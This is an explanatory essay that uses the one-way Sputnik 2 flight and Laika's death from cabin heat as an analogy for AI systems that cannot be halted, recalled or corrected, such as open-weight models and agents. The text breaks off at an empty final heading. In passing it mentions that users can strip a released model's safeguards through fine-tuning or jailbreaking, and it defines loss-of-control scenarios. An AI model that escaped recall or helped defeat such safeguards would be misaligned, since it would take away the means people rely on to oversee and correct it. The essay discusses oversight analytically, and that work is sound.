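# Sputnik 2, Laika and the oversight of AI systems that cannot be shut down or recalled

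## The flight of Sputnik 2 and the question it raises about AI

Sputnik 2 was the second artificial satellite and the first to carry an animal. The Soviet Union launched it on 3 November 1957 with a dog named Laika on board. The spacecraft's builders had neither the technology nor the time to make it able to return, and Laika died in orbit when her cabin overheated. Sputnik 2 circled the Earth until April 1958, most of that time with dead batteries.

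Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about a somewhat similar situation, in which an organisation puts a capable system into use and later finds that it cannot reliably stop or recall it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the extreme form, a "loss of control scenario", as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. The comparison arises because the makers of Sputnik 2 knew before launch that nothing would come back.

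### The flight

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 into orbit on a converted R-7, its intercontinental ballistic missile. The satellite was an 83.6-kilogram metal sphere that did little but transmit a radio signal for three weeks. Sergei Korolev, whose design bureau OKB-1 had built both the missile and the satellite, gave his senior staff a holiday, but it was short because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted another satellite in time for 7 November, the fortieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Accounts of their conversation vary, but most agree that Khrushchev proposed the date and Korolev suggested sending a dog, according to *Challenge to Apollo*, Siddiqi's (2000) history of the Soviet space programme. A government decree of January 1956, cited in RussianSpaceWeb's *Origin of the Sputnik-2 project*, had already listed the launch of live organisms among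 the satellite programme's tasks.

The order for the second satellite came within days. Siddiqi dates it to 12 October and the formal start of construction to 10 October, while RussianSpaceWeb's *Decision to fly a dog on the second artificial satellite* gives both dates for the order because the Russian sources disagree. Korolev's staff had between 22 and 24 days before launch. They shipped the rocket to the launch range at Tyura-Tam in Kazakhstan, today's Baikonur, by 18 October. Around midday on 31 October technicians put Laika into her container, and by nightfall they had fixed the payload to the rocket. She spent more than two and a half days in the container before launch.

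Sputnik 2 lifted off at 05:30 Moscow time on 3 November, although one Russian source gives 07:22. The engine of the rocket's central core stage shut down 297 seconds after liftoff, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Sputnik-2 enters orbit*. The craft was then moving at almost eight kilometres a second, fast enough to stay in orbit without further thrust. Its altitude ranged from 225 to 1,671 kilometres. Each orbit took about 104 minutes, according to Drew Ex Machina's *Sputnik 2 The First Animal in Orbit*.

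Sputnik 2's batteries ran out on 10 November, ending its transmissions. It stayed in orbit without power for another 155 days. Thin air at the low end of the orbit, rather than an engine, slowed it a little on every pass until it dropped into the denser atmosphere and burned up on 14 April 1958, after 162 days in space. Many people reportedly saw the trail of fire, which passed over New York and reached the Amazon about ten minutes later.

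### The spacecraft

The payload weighed 508 kilograms, six times as much as Sputnik 1. It was roughly a cone, four metres high and two metres across at the base. The dog's cabin was a sealed aluminium cylinder, and RussianSpaceWeb's *Design of Sputnik-2* gives its size as 80 centimetres long and 64 across. Above it, a metal frame held a sphere that OKB-1 had made as the spare for Sputnik 1, with two radio transmitters and batteries inside. The top held instruments for measuring ultraviolet light and X-rays from the Sun.

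Inside the cabin, chemical panels gave off oxygen and absorbed carbon dioxide and moisture, and a fan moved the air, which does not circulate by itself in weightlessness. Laika wore a harness that let her stand, sit, lie down and move slightly backwards and forwards. A feeder modelled on a machine-gun belt carried trays of jellied food. The air system and feeder ran automatically. Sensors measured her breathing, heartbeat and blood pressure, and the craft sent these readings, called telemetry, to the ground by radio. To save battery power, a timer limited the transmissions to about fifteen minutes per orbit.

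The payload stayed attached to the core stage of the R-7 for the whole flight and used the rocket's own telemetry system. Most of the mass in orbit was therefore the empty rocket. RussianSpaceWeb puts the total at 7.79 tonnes, with the payload making up about a fifteenth. The Communist Party's Central Committee was promised in a secret note that the equipment would work for five to seven days. The food would have lasted twenty days, according to RussianSpaceWeb's figures.

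### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and produces an output, such as an answer, a prediction or a picture. Developers train a modern model on large amounts of data rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Training adjusts a great many numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model. Customers usually use an AI system, which combines a model with other parts, such as a chat window and a filter that blocks certain requests.

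A developer can offer a model to the public in two ways. In a hosted deployment, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Customers send requests and receive outputs over the internet, but they never get a copy of the model. The developer can refuse a customer, replace the model overnight, or shut the service down.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can copy, change and run them. Open source is a stricter label that also requires things like the source code and training data, on terms that let people use them for any purpose. The developer can later take down the download page, but the copies on other people's machines remain. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI and its regulation, treats it as a fact that nobody can recall such models after release. Users can also get around the developer's safeguards, for example by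 fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data they choose, or by jailbreaking, which means writing prompts designed to defeat the safeguards.

Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach the same view in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They write that a model's risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" once its weights are public, though they also say open weights benefit research and customisation. They estimate that the best open-weight models trail the most advanced models by three to twelve months, depending on the ability, so the difficulty of recall applies to strong systems as well as weak ones.

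An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one. A system that searches for flights, fills in the forms and pays for the tickets is an agent, but a chatbot that suggests an itinerary is not. Casper and colleagues' definition includes the ability to make plans, cope with uncertain outcomes and hand tasks to other agents. An agent can run on a hosted model or on one whose weights its user has downloaded.

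### Four meanings of "shutting down"

"Shutting down" an AI system can refer to several operations that require different tools, and someone may be able to perform one but not the others.

Halting a system means stopping it from operating, wherever it is. The red button at the foot of an escalator stops the steps but leaves the people on them halfway up. A halt does not reverse what the system has already done, so stopping an agent partway through a batch of payments does not return the money it has sent.

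Recovering a spacecraft means bringing it or its passenger back to the ground intact, while recalling an AI system means withdrawing every working copy from use. If a publisher tries to recall a misprinted edition from every shop and private shelf, missing one copy leaves the recall incomplete. Recalling an AI model's weights is harder still, because each holder can make more copies at almost no cost.

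Correction means changing how a system behaves while it stays where it is and remains in use, as when a phone receives a software update. It requires a working channel to the system and a recipient who accepts the change. The developer of a hosted model controls both the channel and whether the change is accepted. After an open-weight release, the developer can publish a repaired version, but people who prefer the old one can keep running it.

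A system can also expire, which means it stops working without any command because its power, orbit, permission or access runs out. Sputnik 2 expired in two stages, first when its batteries failed and then, 155 days later, when its orbit decayed. Expiry works even when nobody can reach the machine, but its timing is set in advance or left to nature, so it may come too early to protect a passenger or too late to protect a bystander. An AI system's weights are numbers in a file and do not wear out, so if the system stops by itself, the cause is something around it, such as an unpaid server bill or an expired password.

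The answer to "can they turn it off?" depends on these distinctions. When the developer of a hosted model switches off its servers, it both halts and recalls the model, provided that nobody else has a copy. Each user of an open-weight model can halt the copy on their own machine, but no one can halt every copy. Sputnik 2 reached expiry without ever being recovered.

### The question

In October 1957, a group of capable engineers facing a fixed deadline accepted a design for Sputnik 2 that had no means of recovery. Does their decision tell us anything about AI systems that people deploy without a reliable way to halt or recall them, for example because the weights are public? A stop command is not reliable if it works only while the system is behaving well, or only while the one person who knows the procedure is available.

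Sputnik 2, a dog's cabin bolted to an empty missile, has very little in common with an AI model, which is a file of numbers, and a comparison between them as machines may well fail. A comparison between the decisions people made about them could still hold, because people under a deadline may give up the same kind of thing in both cases. Spacecraft engineers later found methods for return and disposal, which may or may not carry over to software. Assessing the comparison depends on getting the facts of 1957 right.

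The popular version of Laika's story contains errors, and several affect the comparison with AI. Smithsonian magazine's *Laika Declassified* (2017) attributes their persistence to Soviet secrecy, the complexity of spaceflight and the number of versions that circulate online. Zak's *The USSR orbits second artificial satellite with dog Laika onboard* includes a table correcting common beliefs about who pushed for the mission, how long the craft took to build, whether it should have separated from its rocket, and how Laika died. The confusion extends beyond casual retellings. Harford writes in *Korolev's Triple Play*, a paper adapted from a biography of Korolev, that the capsule failed to separate from its booster, but Siddiqi writes that Korolev's engineers designed the two to stay together.

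These points determine what the flight is an example of. If the builders could have fitted a way back but left it out to meet the anniversary, the flight is an example of haste, and a few more weeks would have saved the dog. If nobody in 1957 could have brought an animal down from orbit, a few more weeks would not have made her return possible, and the decision to examine is the one to launch at all. The length of Laika's life determines how long the ability to intervene would have been useful to people on the ground. If she lived for a week, they would have had that week to act. If she lived for a few hours, help would have had to come almost at once, from people who already knew what was going wrong. The designers had planned how the flight would end for her if the craft carried a device to euthanize her. Otherwise, they had let her death depend on conditions in the cabin and how long its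 batteries lasted.

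## Why Sputnik 2 had no way to bring Laika back

Soviet engineers had listed recovery from orbit among their goals more than three years before Laika flew, yet her spacecraft had no equipment for it. The usual explanation is the deadline. Zak writes that Cold War politics left the designers no time to develop a heat shield. It may also be that nobody in 1957 knew how to bring a spacecraft down intact, that the rocket was too weak to lift the extra equipment, or that the flight's purpose did not require the dog to return. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they have different implications for what would have happened in October 1957 if Khrushchev had had no anniversary to celebrate.

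### Plans made before the deadline

In May 1954 Mikhail Tikhonravov, who led satellite research at the military institute NII-4, completed a memorandum that the Soviet state kept secret for 37 years. Korolev forwarded it to the government and wrote in his cover letter that work on the R-7 made it possible to speak of developing a satellite "in the near future" (quoted in NASA's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*).

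Tikhonravov proposed that engineers pursue three immediate goals in parallel: putting a simple satellite into orbit, sending a person straight up into space on a rocket, and recovering part of a satellite from orbit. He wanted to recover a "special cassette" of scientific data, which Siddiqi, in *Challenge to Apollo*, takes to mean film of the Earth's surface. Later satellites would carry an animal. Tikhonravov also reviewed ways to bring down a satellite, or part of one, including a ballistic fall and a descent on wings.

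The satellite that the government approved in January 1956 was more modest. Object D, as the engineers called it, would weigh up to 1,400 kilograms and fly "unoriented", with nothing on board to control which way it pointed. This mattered for recovery because a satellite has to be pointing the right way when it fires an engine against its direction of travel to come down at a chosen time.

Dogs stayed in the plans. By 1955 a design group at OKB-1 was working on a series of satellites, the second of which, D-2, would carry a dog, according to RussianSpaceWeb. In September 1956 Korolev signed a revised plan for Object D with eight scientific goals, the last being research into keeping an animal alive in orbit. That same month Mstislav Keldysh, the mathematician who chaired the Academy of Sciences' satellite commission, told the Academy's leaders that the dog would live without gravity and under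 cosmic radiation, and that a large meteoric particle might pierce the craft. In the passages Harford quotes, Keldysh did not mention getting the dog back.

Russian sources have released few details of the version of Object D with a dog cabin, so Siddiqi can only presume that the cabin was not recoverable. If he is right, OKB-1 was planning a one-way flight for a dog about a year before anyone asked for an anniversary satellite. The anniversary deadline would then explain the date of Laika's flight and its hasty preparation, but not why the flight was one-way.

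In late 1956 Tikhonravov, whose group had just moved to OKB-1, began work on two oriented variants of Object D. OD-2 would carry dogs, and OD-1 was a reconnaissance satellite that would return its exposed film to Earth in a conical capsule. Korolev apparently wrote to the government on 2 July 1957 for permission to develop OD-1, but the government issued a formal decree on a reconnaissance satellite only in May 1959. So in the autumn of 1957, the closest OKB-1 had to a plan for recovering anything from orbit was an unapproved proposal to return film.

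### What a return from orbit would have taken

Dogs had been coming back from rocket flights since 22 July 1951. On these vertical flights, a converted missile carried the animals to the edge of space or beyond, and they fell back to Earth. In the 1954 series, the two dogs on each flight wore pressure suits and ejected separately on the way down, one from roughly eighty kilometres or higher and the other from about forty. Korolev told a Moscow conference in April 1956 that the programme had made fifteen such launches by the end of 1955, with three major failures.

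By 1957 the dogs were riding in a sealed cabin on a larger rocket, the R-2A. On its first flight, on 16 May, two dogs named Ryzhaya and Damka reached 212 kilometres and spent about six minutes weightless. The rocket's nose separated at the top of the climb, fell freely, and began to open three parachutes at five kilometres. OKB-1 flew at least four more of these missions successfully by 9 September. Then its engineers turned a container they had set aside for the next R-2A flight into Laika's cabin.

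Laika therefore flew in a cabin closely related to one that had repeatedly brought dogs home. The return equipment on an R-2A was mostly parachutes, which deal with the last few kilometres of a fall. Keeping it would not have been enough to bring Laika back because, unlike a rocket fired straight up, a satellite stays up until something slows it. Sputnik 2 had no system for controlling its orientation, according to RussianSpaceWeb, and the only large engine in orbit with Laika belonged to the spent rocket stage.

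Bringing Laika back would also have meant protecting her from the heat of reentry. A capsule that falls from 212 kilometres reaches about two kilometres a second before thick air begins to slow it, while Sputnik 2 was moving at about eight. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so each kilogram of the satellite carried around fifteen times as much energy, roughly 31 megajoules against two. A returning craft has to shed nearly all of that energy in the atmosphere, mostly as heat, without fatally overheating whoever is inside.

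OKB-1 had recently struggled to get dummy warheads through re-entry intact. The R-7 made its first successful long-range flight on 21 August 1957, covering 6,500 kilometres, but the heat shield of its dummy warhead broke up ten kilometres above the target area. About 500 men spent almost a week collecting the remains. On the next flight, on 7 September, the warhead container also disintegrated. The missile was the bureau's most important project and had the military's full attention, so neglect did not cause the trouble with its heat shield.

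However, warheads are an imperfect guide to how a dog capsule would have fared. As TIME explained shortly after Laika's death, a missile's warhead plunges into the atmosphere at a steep angle and meets dense air suddenly, with a deceleration that would kill any passenger. A satellite has more energy to lose, but it can lose it gradually by passing through the thin upper air, so a heat-resistant skin and good insulation might be enough. The broken warheads therefore do not prove that a capsule would have burned up, but they do mean that in October 1957 Korolev's engineers had yet to bring anything down intact at close to orbital speed.

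Between September 1957 and January 1958, the months around Laika's flight, researchers were still narrowing down how heavy a returning capsule's heat protection would need to be and what temperatures it would face. A group under the engineer Konstantin Feoktistov began designing a capsule to bring back a human passenger in the spring of 1958. One member, Konstantin Shustin, miscalculated the thickness of the protective layer by a factor of two, but the mistake did no harm because Korolev had already told the group to multiply the required thickness by four. In August 1958 Korolev, Feoktistov and two colleagues signed a report on the design, which put the first flight with a person on board no earlier than December 1960.

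Weight was another obstacle. In ground tests in late 1956, the R-7's engines had produced less thrust per kilogram of propellant than planned, too little to launch Object D, which was one reason Korolev switched to the much smaller Sputnik 1. For Sputnik 2, the engineers removed some of the rocket's flight-control equipment and altered the flight profile to use as much of the propellant as possible, according to Zak. These changes allowed a payload of 508 kilograms. The spacecraft that Feoktistov's group designed weighed five tonnes or more, and the part that returned weighed just over three. Object D, the heaviest satellite that an R-7 launched in its first year of orbital flights, weighed 1,327 kilograms.

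Those figures are for a person staying up for as long as ten days. A capsule for one dog on a shorter flight could have been much lighter, though it is hard to say by how much, since nobody seems to have designed one in 1957. Weight would probably have made a return difficult even if OKB-1 had had a proven heat shield. It had none, so whether the rocket could lift one never became a practical question.

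### Who wanted the flight

If the technology to bring a dog back did not exist, the decision that mattered was to put one on board anyway. Accounts of October 1957 disagree about whether Korolev was eager to do so or had little choice.

Boris Chertok, one of Korolev's closest associates, described in his memoirs how Khrushchev pressured Korolev. According to RussianSpaceWeb's summary, Khrushchev telephoned Korolev, Keldysh and the defence-industry official Konstantin Rudnev and hinted that he wanted a new satellite by the holiday. Korolev protested that rushing the satellite might end in a launch disaster, but Khrushchev insisted. The Moscow Times (2017) quotes Chertok as saying that the designers had one month and "could not just send that ball up again".

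Khrushchev's son Sergei denied that his father ever pressed the rocket engineers to mark holidays with launches. He said Khrushchev only asked whether another launch might be possible to brighten the occasion. Korolev eagerly took up the idea and called back a few days later to promise a dog. In Siddiqi's account, Khrushchev asked casually and Korolev proposed the dog without hesitation in the same conversation. Georgy Grechko, an engineer at the bureau who later became a cosmonaut, told Harford he had heard the story from Korolev. In that account, Khrushchev asked for "something new in space". Grechko thought the month that followed was the happiest of Korolev's life.

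Chertok also describes the meeting where Korolev took the idea to the council of chief designers, the informal group that ran the rocket programme. Chertok was ill and missed it, so he relied on Konstantin Bushuyev, another of Korolev's deputies, who was there. Korolev opened by proposing to orbit a dog. He reportedly hoped that his colleagues would reject the deadline as unrealistic, but they embraced the plan "with a gambler's enthusiasm".

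None of these witnesses is ideal. Sergei Khrushchev was defending his father. Chertok was repeating what Bushuyev had told him about the meeting, and neither man could know what Korolev hoped for. Grechko got his version from Korolev, who Zak thinks played up "Khrushchev's order" to make his staff work harder, although Zak's source for this seems to be Sergei Khrushchev's memoir again. On balance, it is easier to believe that Korolev was eager. He had been pushing for animals in orbit since 1955, he wanted to put a person there next, and a leader's enthusiasm was the best chance he would get. He could also have been genuinely worried about a failed launch.

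The deadline became firm, whatever tone Khrushchev first used. Frol Kozlov, whom he put in charge of the logistics, told Korolev that the launch had to happen in time for the holiday "without fail". But nobody in any of these versions orders Korolev to send a dog, an idea that came from the engineers.

According to RussianSpaceWeb, the council discussed telemetry, batteries and food. Somebody suggested saving weight with a feeder that held a single meal, because the aim was only to show that an animal could eat in weightlessness. The craft ended up carrying much more food than that. The account doesn't mention anyone asking how the dog would come down. It is a second-hand summary of one meeting, so it is weak evidence that nobody raised the question. Still, the omission fits the 1956 plan for Object D, in which the stated goal was an animal's survival in orbit. Radio measurements could show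 whether the animal survived, so meeting that goal did not require bringing it back.

### The shortcuts

The designers had less than four weeks left and the dog-carrying version of Object D was too far from ready, so they assembled a new craft from what they already had, including the R-2A container and the spare sphere from Sputnik 1. They also reused the first satellite's rudimentary temperature control, which had been sufficient for batteries and radios but would prove inadequate for a dog.

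Chertok wrote that the bureau abandoned all its traditions and built the satellite without a preliminary design, "or any kind of design". Zak writes that the workshops made most of the parts from sketches while engineers moved onto the factory floor to help. Only three elements had proper blueprints. The workers built the flight model and its full-scale mock-up at the same time, so they could hardly have used the mock-up to find mistakes in the flight model. Grechko recalled that Korolev dropped quality checks and told everyone to follow their conscience.

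Even the timer that limited the transmissions was improvised. Viktor Kuznetsov, the council's expert on flight control, offered to build it from three Pobeda alarm clocks, with a ninety-minute cycle. Korolev pointed out that an orbit would take 88 or 89 minutes. Kuznetsov replied that he could make a ninety-minute one, and conceded that the transmissions would gradually drift out of range of the Soviet ground stations. Keldysh and a colleague were content to let the Americans pick up the signals.

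Zak disputes the claim that OKB-1 developed Sputnik 2 in under a month, because the cabin and the equipment container already existed and the bureau had years of experience with flying dogs. Yevgeny Shabarov, a deputy whom Korolev called back from a Black Sea resort, remembered Korolev telling him to look over "the technical documentation". RussianSpaceWeb suggests this may mean that drawings for such a satellite already existed. That would be hard to reconcile with Chertok's description, unless the drawings were of an earlier concept that the workshops did not follow.

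The designers left the satellite attached to its rocket so that they would not have to build a second telemetry system, a shortcut that has caused lasting confusion. Sputnik 1 had just shown that a spent stage, despite its size, would stay in orbit for a reasonable time. Siddiqi adds that they expected the arrangement to help keep the dog's container cool. Harford instead writes that the capsule failed to separate, and blames that supposed failure for the overheating that killed her.

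The documents rule out the story that Sputnik 2 failed to separate from its rocket as planned. On 16 October, eighteen days before the launch, Korolev sent the party's Central Committee a note describing a satellite mounted on the rocket's second stage, with a combined mass of 7.5 tonnes. Senior officials endorsed the note and the party leadership approved it the next day. RussianSpaceWeb reports that Korolev also proposed announcing that the satellite and the stage would stay together, probably to head off rumours of a failed separation, which spread anyway. The announced weight would cover only the payload, so that foreigners could not work out the size of the missile.

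In the same note, Korolev warned that there was so little time before the launch that setting up the ground stations to receive the scientific data was proving seriously difficult. The deadline made the flight harder to follow from the ground, and it left the cabin with a cooling system that nobody had designed for an animal. It was not the reason Sputnik 2 lacked return equipment. Fixing the cabin to a spent rocket stage made a descent even less feasible, but the engineers had no return capability to begin with.

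### What officials said in November 1957

The people who prepared Laika knew she would die. Vladimir Yazdovskiy, the air force doctor who ran the medical side of the flight, took her home beforehand to play with his children. "She had only a very short time to live, you see", he later explained.

The public learned more slowly that Laika could not return. Some early stories in the Western press described her parachuting back to Earth, according to Smithsonian magazine. On 8 November the daily Soviet bulletins stopped mentioning her. Over the following days Soviet scientists and state media gave three explanations for why she was not coming back, which do not quite agree.

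Aleksei Pokrovsky, a physiologist who trained the space dogs, said that nobody had solved the problem of recovery, so "it would have been useless" to burden the satellite with recovery equipment, TIME reported. His point was that the equipment would not have worked and its weight would have been wasted, though people sometimes read his argument as mainly about weight.

Vladimir Chernigovsky, another physiologist, told the newspaper *Moscow News* that the dog "had to perish" because Sputnik 2 was not going to return. The New Zealand newspaper *Press* reported his remarks in *Russians Unable to Retrieve Space Dog* (1957). This explanation is circular, since the question was why the satellite would not return. He spoke of Laika's death as following from "the conditions of the experiment", as if those were fixed before anyone considered the dog.

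Moscow Radio took a third position, announcing on 13 November that animals could be brought back from satellites but that "at present such is not the aim". As evidence, it cited the dogs that had ejected from rockets and landed by parachute, and it assured listeners that engineers could build something similar for a Sputnik.

Pokrovsky and Moscow Radio cannot both be right. The radio's only precedent was the vertical flights, on which a dog had to lose only a small fraction of an orbiting dog's speed and needed no engine to start her descent. A state broadcaster also had an obvious motive to present an inability as a choice. Pokrovsky is the better witness because he was admitting to a gap in Soviet technology during a propaganda triumph, but he is far from a perfect one. The Soviet announcement that week attributed Laika's death to asphyxiation, when the cause was her overheated cabin, and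 *Pravda* maintained that her condition had been satisfactory throughout the experiment. The main reason to believe his account of the recovery problem is that the design history and the broken warheads support it.

The flight's purpose did not require bringing Laika back, which may partly explain why it had no return. The engineers wanted to know whether an animal could live in orbit, and they could learn that by radio. But Tikhonravov had already wanted to bring things back from orbit in 1954, and the research was supposed to lead to human flight, which requires a return. The planners seem to have narrowed the goal to fit what they could do. This narrower goal made it easier to launch without a way to bring Laika back, and it is probably why the accounts record no argument about doing so.

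### The flight without an anniversary

Even if Khrushchev had made no request, Sputnik 2 would have had no way to bring a dog back. With another few months, the engineers could have tested the cabin properly, designed a cooling system for it and set up more ground stations. Laika, or whichever dog flew in her place, might then have lived for days. But nobody recovered anything from orbit until August 1960, some 33 months after Sputnik 2 took off, and both superpowers were working hard on the problem by then.

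So the realistic alternatives were a later one-way flight or a wait of nearly three years, and the evidence does not settle which Korolev would have chosen. The plans for Object D suggest the one-way flight, if Siddiqi's presumption about the cabin is correct. So does Korolev's fear of the Americans, which had led him to bring the launch of Sputnik 1 forward by two days because he wrongly suspected they were about to launch a satellite. On the other hand, when Object D finally reached orbit in May 1958, it carried twelve scientific experiments and no dog. The test programme that OKB-1 drew up that August put one or two dog flights immediately before the first human one, in a spacecraft designed to return. Without the anniversary, the bureau might therefore have been willing to wait. But Laika had already flown by May 1958, and a second dog on a one-way flight would have taught the engineers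 less and impressed the world less.

Limited support from the Soviet government may partly explain why the technology for recovery was missing in 1957. Tikhonravov had asked for work on recovery to proceed in parallel with work on the first satellite. The government gave him a low-priority satellite with no orientation system and did not formally approve the film-return proposal. More support in 1954 might have brought the first recovery forward, but probably not by three years, because the R-7 team had trouble with heat shields even though its project never lacked priority.

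Siddiqi concludes that the dog had no way back because "neither the technology nor the time was available". Both reasons are accurate, but the second could suggest that the engineers needed only a few more weeks to manage a return, when they needed years. Zak's remark that politics left no time for a heat shield could mislead in the same way.

Neither explanation accounts for the decision to send a dog. By early November Korolev could probably have launched the spare Sputnik 1 sphere with the solar instruments that flew on Sputnik 2, and Khrushchev would have had his satellite for the anniversary. RussianSpaceWeb notes that repeating the first launch was not good enough, and Chertok's comment about the ball makes the same point. Korolev and his colleagues put a dog on board because they wanted to do something new and had the cabin ready, and they knew they had no way to bring her back.

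## How Laika died and what the ground could see or do

Laika died of heat, probably between three and a half and seven hours after launch. The cause is well established, but the time is less certain because ground controllers had no clear readings from her when she died, and the best estimate comes from a later simulation.

### The evidence for the time of death

The earliest account is a secret letter, number SK-3/2468, that Korolev and other senior officials sent to the party's Central Committee on 10 November 1957. The Russian government published it in 2011, and Smithsonian magazine has translated the passage about Laika. The officials reported, from a preliminary analysis of the telemetry, that her breathing and heartbeat were normal for the first three orbits. During the third, the sensors registered her moving and the cabin temperature rose as high as 43 °C. On the second day, during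 orbits 15 to 17, the sensors for blood pressure, heartbeat and breathing showed no data. The officials concluded that she was alive because a separate sensor was still picking up her heart's electrical activity. As of 5 a.m. on 6 November, they had no sign of heartbeat, blood pressure or movement.

Sputnik 2 took about 103.7 minutes to orbit the Earth, so its third orbit ran from roughly three and a half hours after launch to a little over five. The magazine's figure of about four and a half hours for the first three orbits would be right for a 90-minute orbit.

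The evidence that Laika died early comes mainly from *Some Unknown Pages of the Living Organisms' First Orbital Flight* (Malashenkov, 2002), a paper on the medical side of the mission. Malashenkov writes that temperature and humidity in the cabin rose gradually and that the telemetry system failed five to seven hours into the flight. From the fourth orbit on, nobody could tell Laika's condition. Researchers then simulated the flight's conditions on the ground and concluded that she must have died of overheating on the third or fourth orbit. The fourth orbit ended just under seven hours after launch. Malashenkov also reports that the cabin had enough oxygen and did not lose pressure, which counts against suffocation or a leak.

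The letter and the paper are hard to reconcile. If telemetry failed during the first day, the officials could not have had readings from orbits 15 to 17. RussianSpaceWeb's *Aftermath of Laika's flight* records that the solar instrument, which used the same telemetry system, also delivered data on the second day, so the system cannot have failed completely. Perhaps only the medical channels failed, or the craft was transmitting where no Soviet station could receive the signal.

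The heart signal is the only specific evidence that Laika lived into a second day. Anatoly Zak, who wrote the Smithsonian magazine article, doubts it because no other vital sign supports it. The heat is another reason for doubt, since Laika could hardly have survived a day at 43 °C. That is hotter than a dog's body, and panting, a dog's main way of cooling itself, works badly in humid air. None of the published readings shows the cabin cooling down again. A loose electrode or electrical interference might have produced the signal. The officials had promised the Central Committee five to seven days of operation, so they had some reason to interpret it generously.

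Siddiqi (2000) and several Russian sources put the death on the fourth day. The fourth calendar day of the flight was 6 November, so this may be the date by which the officials had recorded no signs of life. Malashenkov's paper has superseded that dating.

Recollections by people who worked with the dogs deserve less weight, though they mostly suggest that Laika died early. Oleg Gazenko, one of the doctors who trained the dogs, said in 1993 that Laika died "soon after launch", according to Smithsonian magazine. *Dog star* (Lapenkova, 2017), an AFP interview with Adilya Kotovskaya, a biologist who also trained Laika, reports that the dog's heartbeat returned to normal after three hours, the temperature began to soar on the ninth orbit, and she died after "a few hours". But the ninth orbit began nearly fourteen hours into the flight, so the orbit number is probably a mistake. Kotovskaya was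 90 and recalling events from sixty years earlier.

### Why the cabin overheated

A satellite has no surrounding air to carry heat away, so it can cool only by radiating heat into space. Its temperature settles where the heat it radiates equals the heat it absorbs from the Sun plus the heat its contents produce. Soviet scientists described in 1959 and 1960 how Sputnik 2's temperature was controlled (Orbital Focus, *Soviet Scientists Describe Sputnik 2*). The builders polished and treated the cabin's aluminium surface so that it would absorb the right amount of sunlight, and forced circulation of the gas inside spread the heat.

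The engineers tried to improve this system, which they had reused from Sputnik 1. Zak writes that they polished the cone joining the satellite to the rocket, added a thermal blanket and fitted copper panels to the telemetry boxes. These changes could only help so much, because a fan can move heat from a dog to the cabin wall, but the wall's temperature and surface limit how fast it radiates that heat.

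The orbit added to the heat. Most satellites cool off in the Earth's shadow on every orbit. According to Smithsonian magazine, Sputnik 2's early orbits were mostly, and perhaps entirely, in sunlight. This was probably because the rocket took off at dawn, and a dawn launch to the north-east puts a satellite on a path close to the line between day and night.

Some accounts add that part of the insulation came off. Drew Ex Machina reports that it may have torn when the satellite failed to separate from its rocket, but also mentions another account, in which the nose cone failed to come away. The builders never planned a separation, but the insulation could still have come loose. Orbital Focus says the craft stayed attached by design and still attributes the heat to loose insulation. However, a system designed for radios, with a dog inside and little or no shade, could have overheated without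 any damage.

According to Malashenkov, the builders could not create a reliable temperature control system in the time they had. The deadline therefore probably explains why Laika died so soon.

### What the ground could see

A telemetry system called Tral sent readings from the cabin to the ground. Its makers had designed it to monitor rockets during ballistic flights, and the engineers had tried it in orbit on Sputnik 1's spent booster, according to The Space Review. Kuznetsov's improvised timer was to save power by running Tral for only 15 minutes in every 90, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

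Suppose the timer flew with that setting and one transmission began just as the craft came into range of the Soviet stations. The timer would have switched Tral on again 90 minutes later, but a full orbit took 103.7 minutes, so the craft would still have been 13.7 minutes, or about an eighth of an orbit, short of the same point. This second transmission would have ended only 1.3 minutes after the craft came into range. The third would have started 27.4 minutes short of the point and ended 12.4 minutes before the craft reached it. Each later transmission would have started another 13.7 minutes further back in the orbit. By the eighth, ten and a half hours after the first, the start would have slipped back almost a full orbit, to 7.8 minutes past the original point, and the transmission would have caught about half of the pass.

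The calculation simplifies the geometry. The Earth turns about 26 degrees during each orbit, so each pass crossed the Soviet Union further west than the one before. Stations spread across such a wide country could have picked up some transmissions that the calculation treats as lost, which may be how the readings from the third orbit were received.

A 90-minute timer would have started each transmission a minute or two late in the 88- or 89-minute orbit that Korolev had expected, and the transmissions would have drifted slowly eastwards. In the real orbit, they would have drifted the other way, roughly ten times as fast.

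It is uncertain whether the timer flew with that 90-minute setting. RussianSpaceWeb confirms that the satellite carried a timer to switch the equipment on over Soviet stations, but gives no interval. Its figures put the planned orbit's high point between 945 and 1,555 kilometres, which implies an orbital period of about 96 to 103 minutes. A 90-minute timer would have been wrong even if the launch had gone to plan, and the builders may have noticed and changed it.

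Accounts of what went wrong also differ. Smithsonian magazine attributes the timing problem to the rocket engine, which cut off late and left the craft in a higher orbit than planned. Drew Ex Machina cites reports that somebody set the timer incorrectly, so that after a couple of orbits it was switching Tral on when the craft was out of range. A timer set for 103 minutes would have slipped by less than a minute per orbit, too little to lose contact that quickly, while one set for 96 minutes would have slipped by nearly eight, enough to miss a whole 15-minute transmission after two orbits. If the reports are right, the setting was well short of the real orbital period, though not necessarily 90 minutes.

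Korolev had warned on 16 October that the ground stations would be hard to get ready. During the first two orbits, while the cabin was warming up, the Soviet trackers could not establish the craft's path accurately, according to RussianSpaceWeb. They did much better on the third, apparently using measurements that the Chinese had reportedly intercepted from an American station in Perth, Australia, and passed on.

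On 25 November the leaders of the rocket industry told the government that twelve stations had received data in 150 sessions. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the solar instrument's share was only nine fragments of two or three minutes each, less than half an hour in all. The craft could not store readings to transmit later. Harford writes that the first tape recorder on a satellite flew on the American Explorer 3 in March 1958. Soviet scientists therefore lost anything Sputnik 2 measured while Tral was off, and they could get data transmitted beyond Soviet range only if a foreign station shared a recording.

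It is also unclear how soon anyone knew about the heat. The 43 °C figure appears in a letter written a week after launch and comes from data that analysts were still processing. Someone may have seen the reading as it arrived, but the letter does not show whether anyone did.

### What the ground could do

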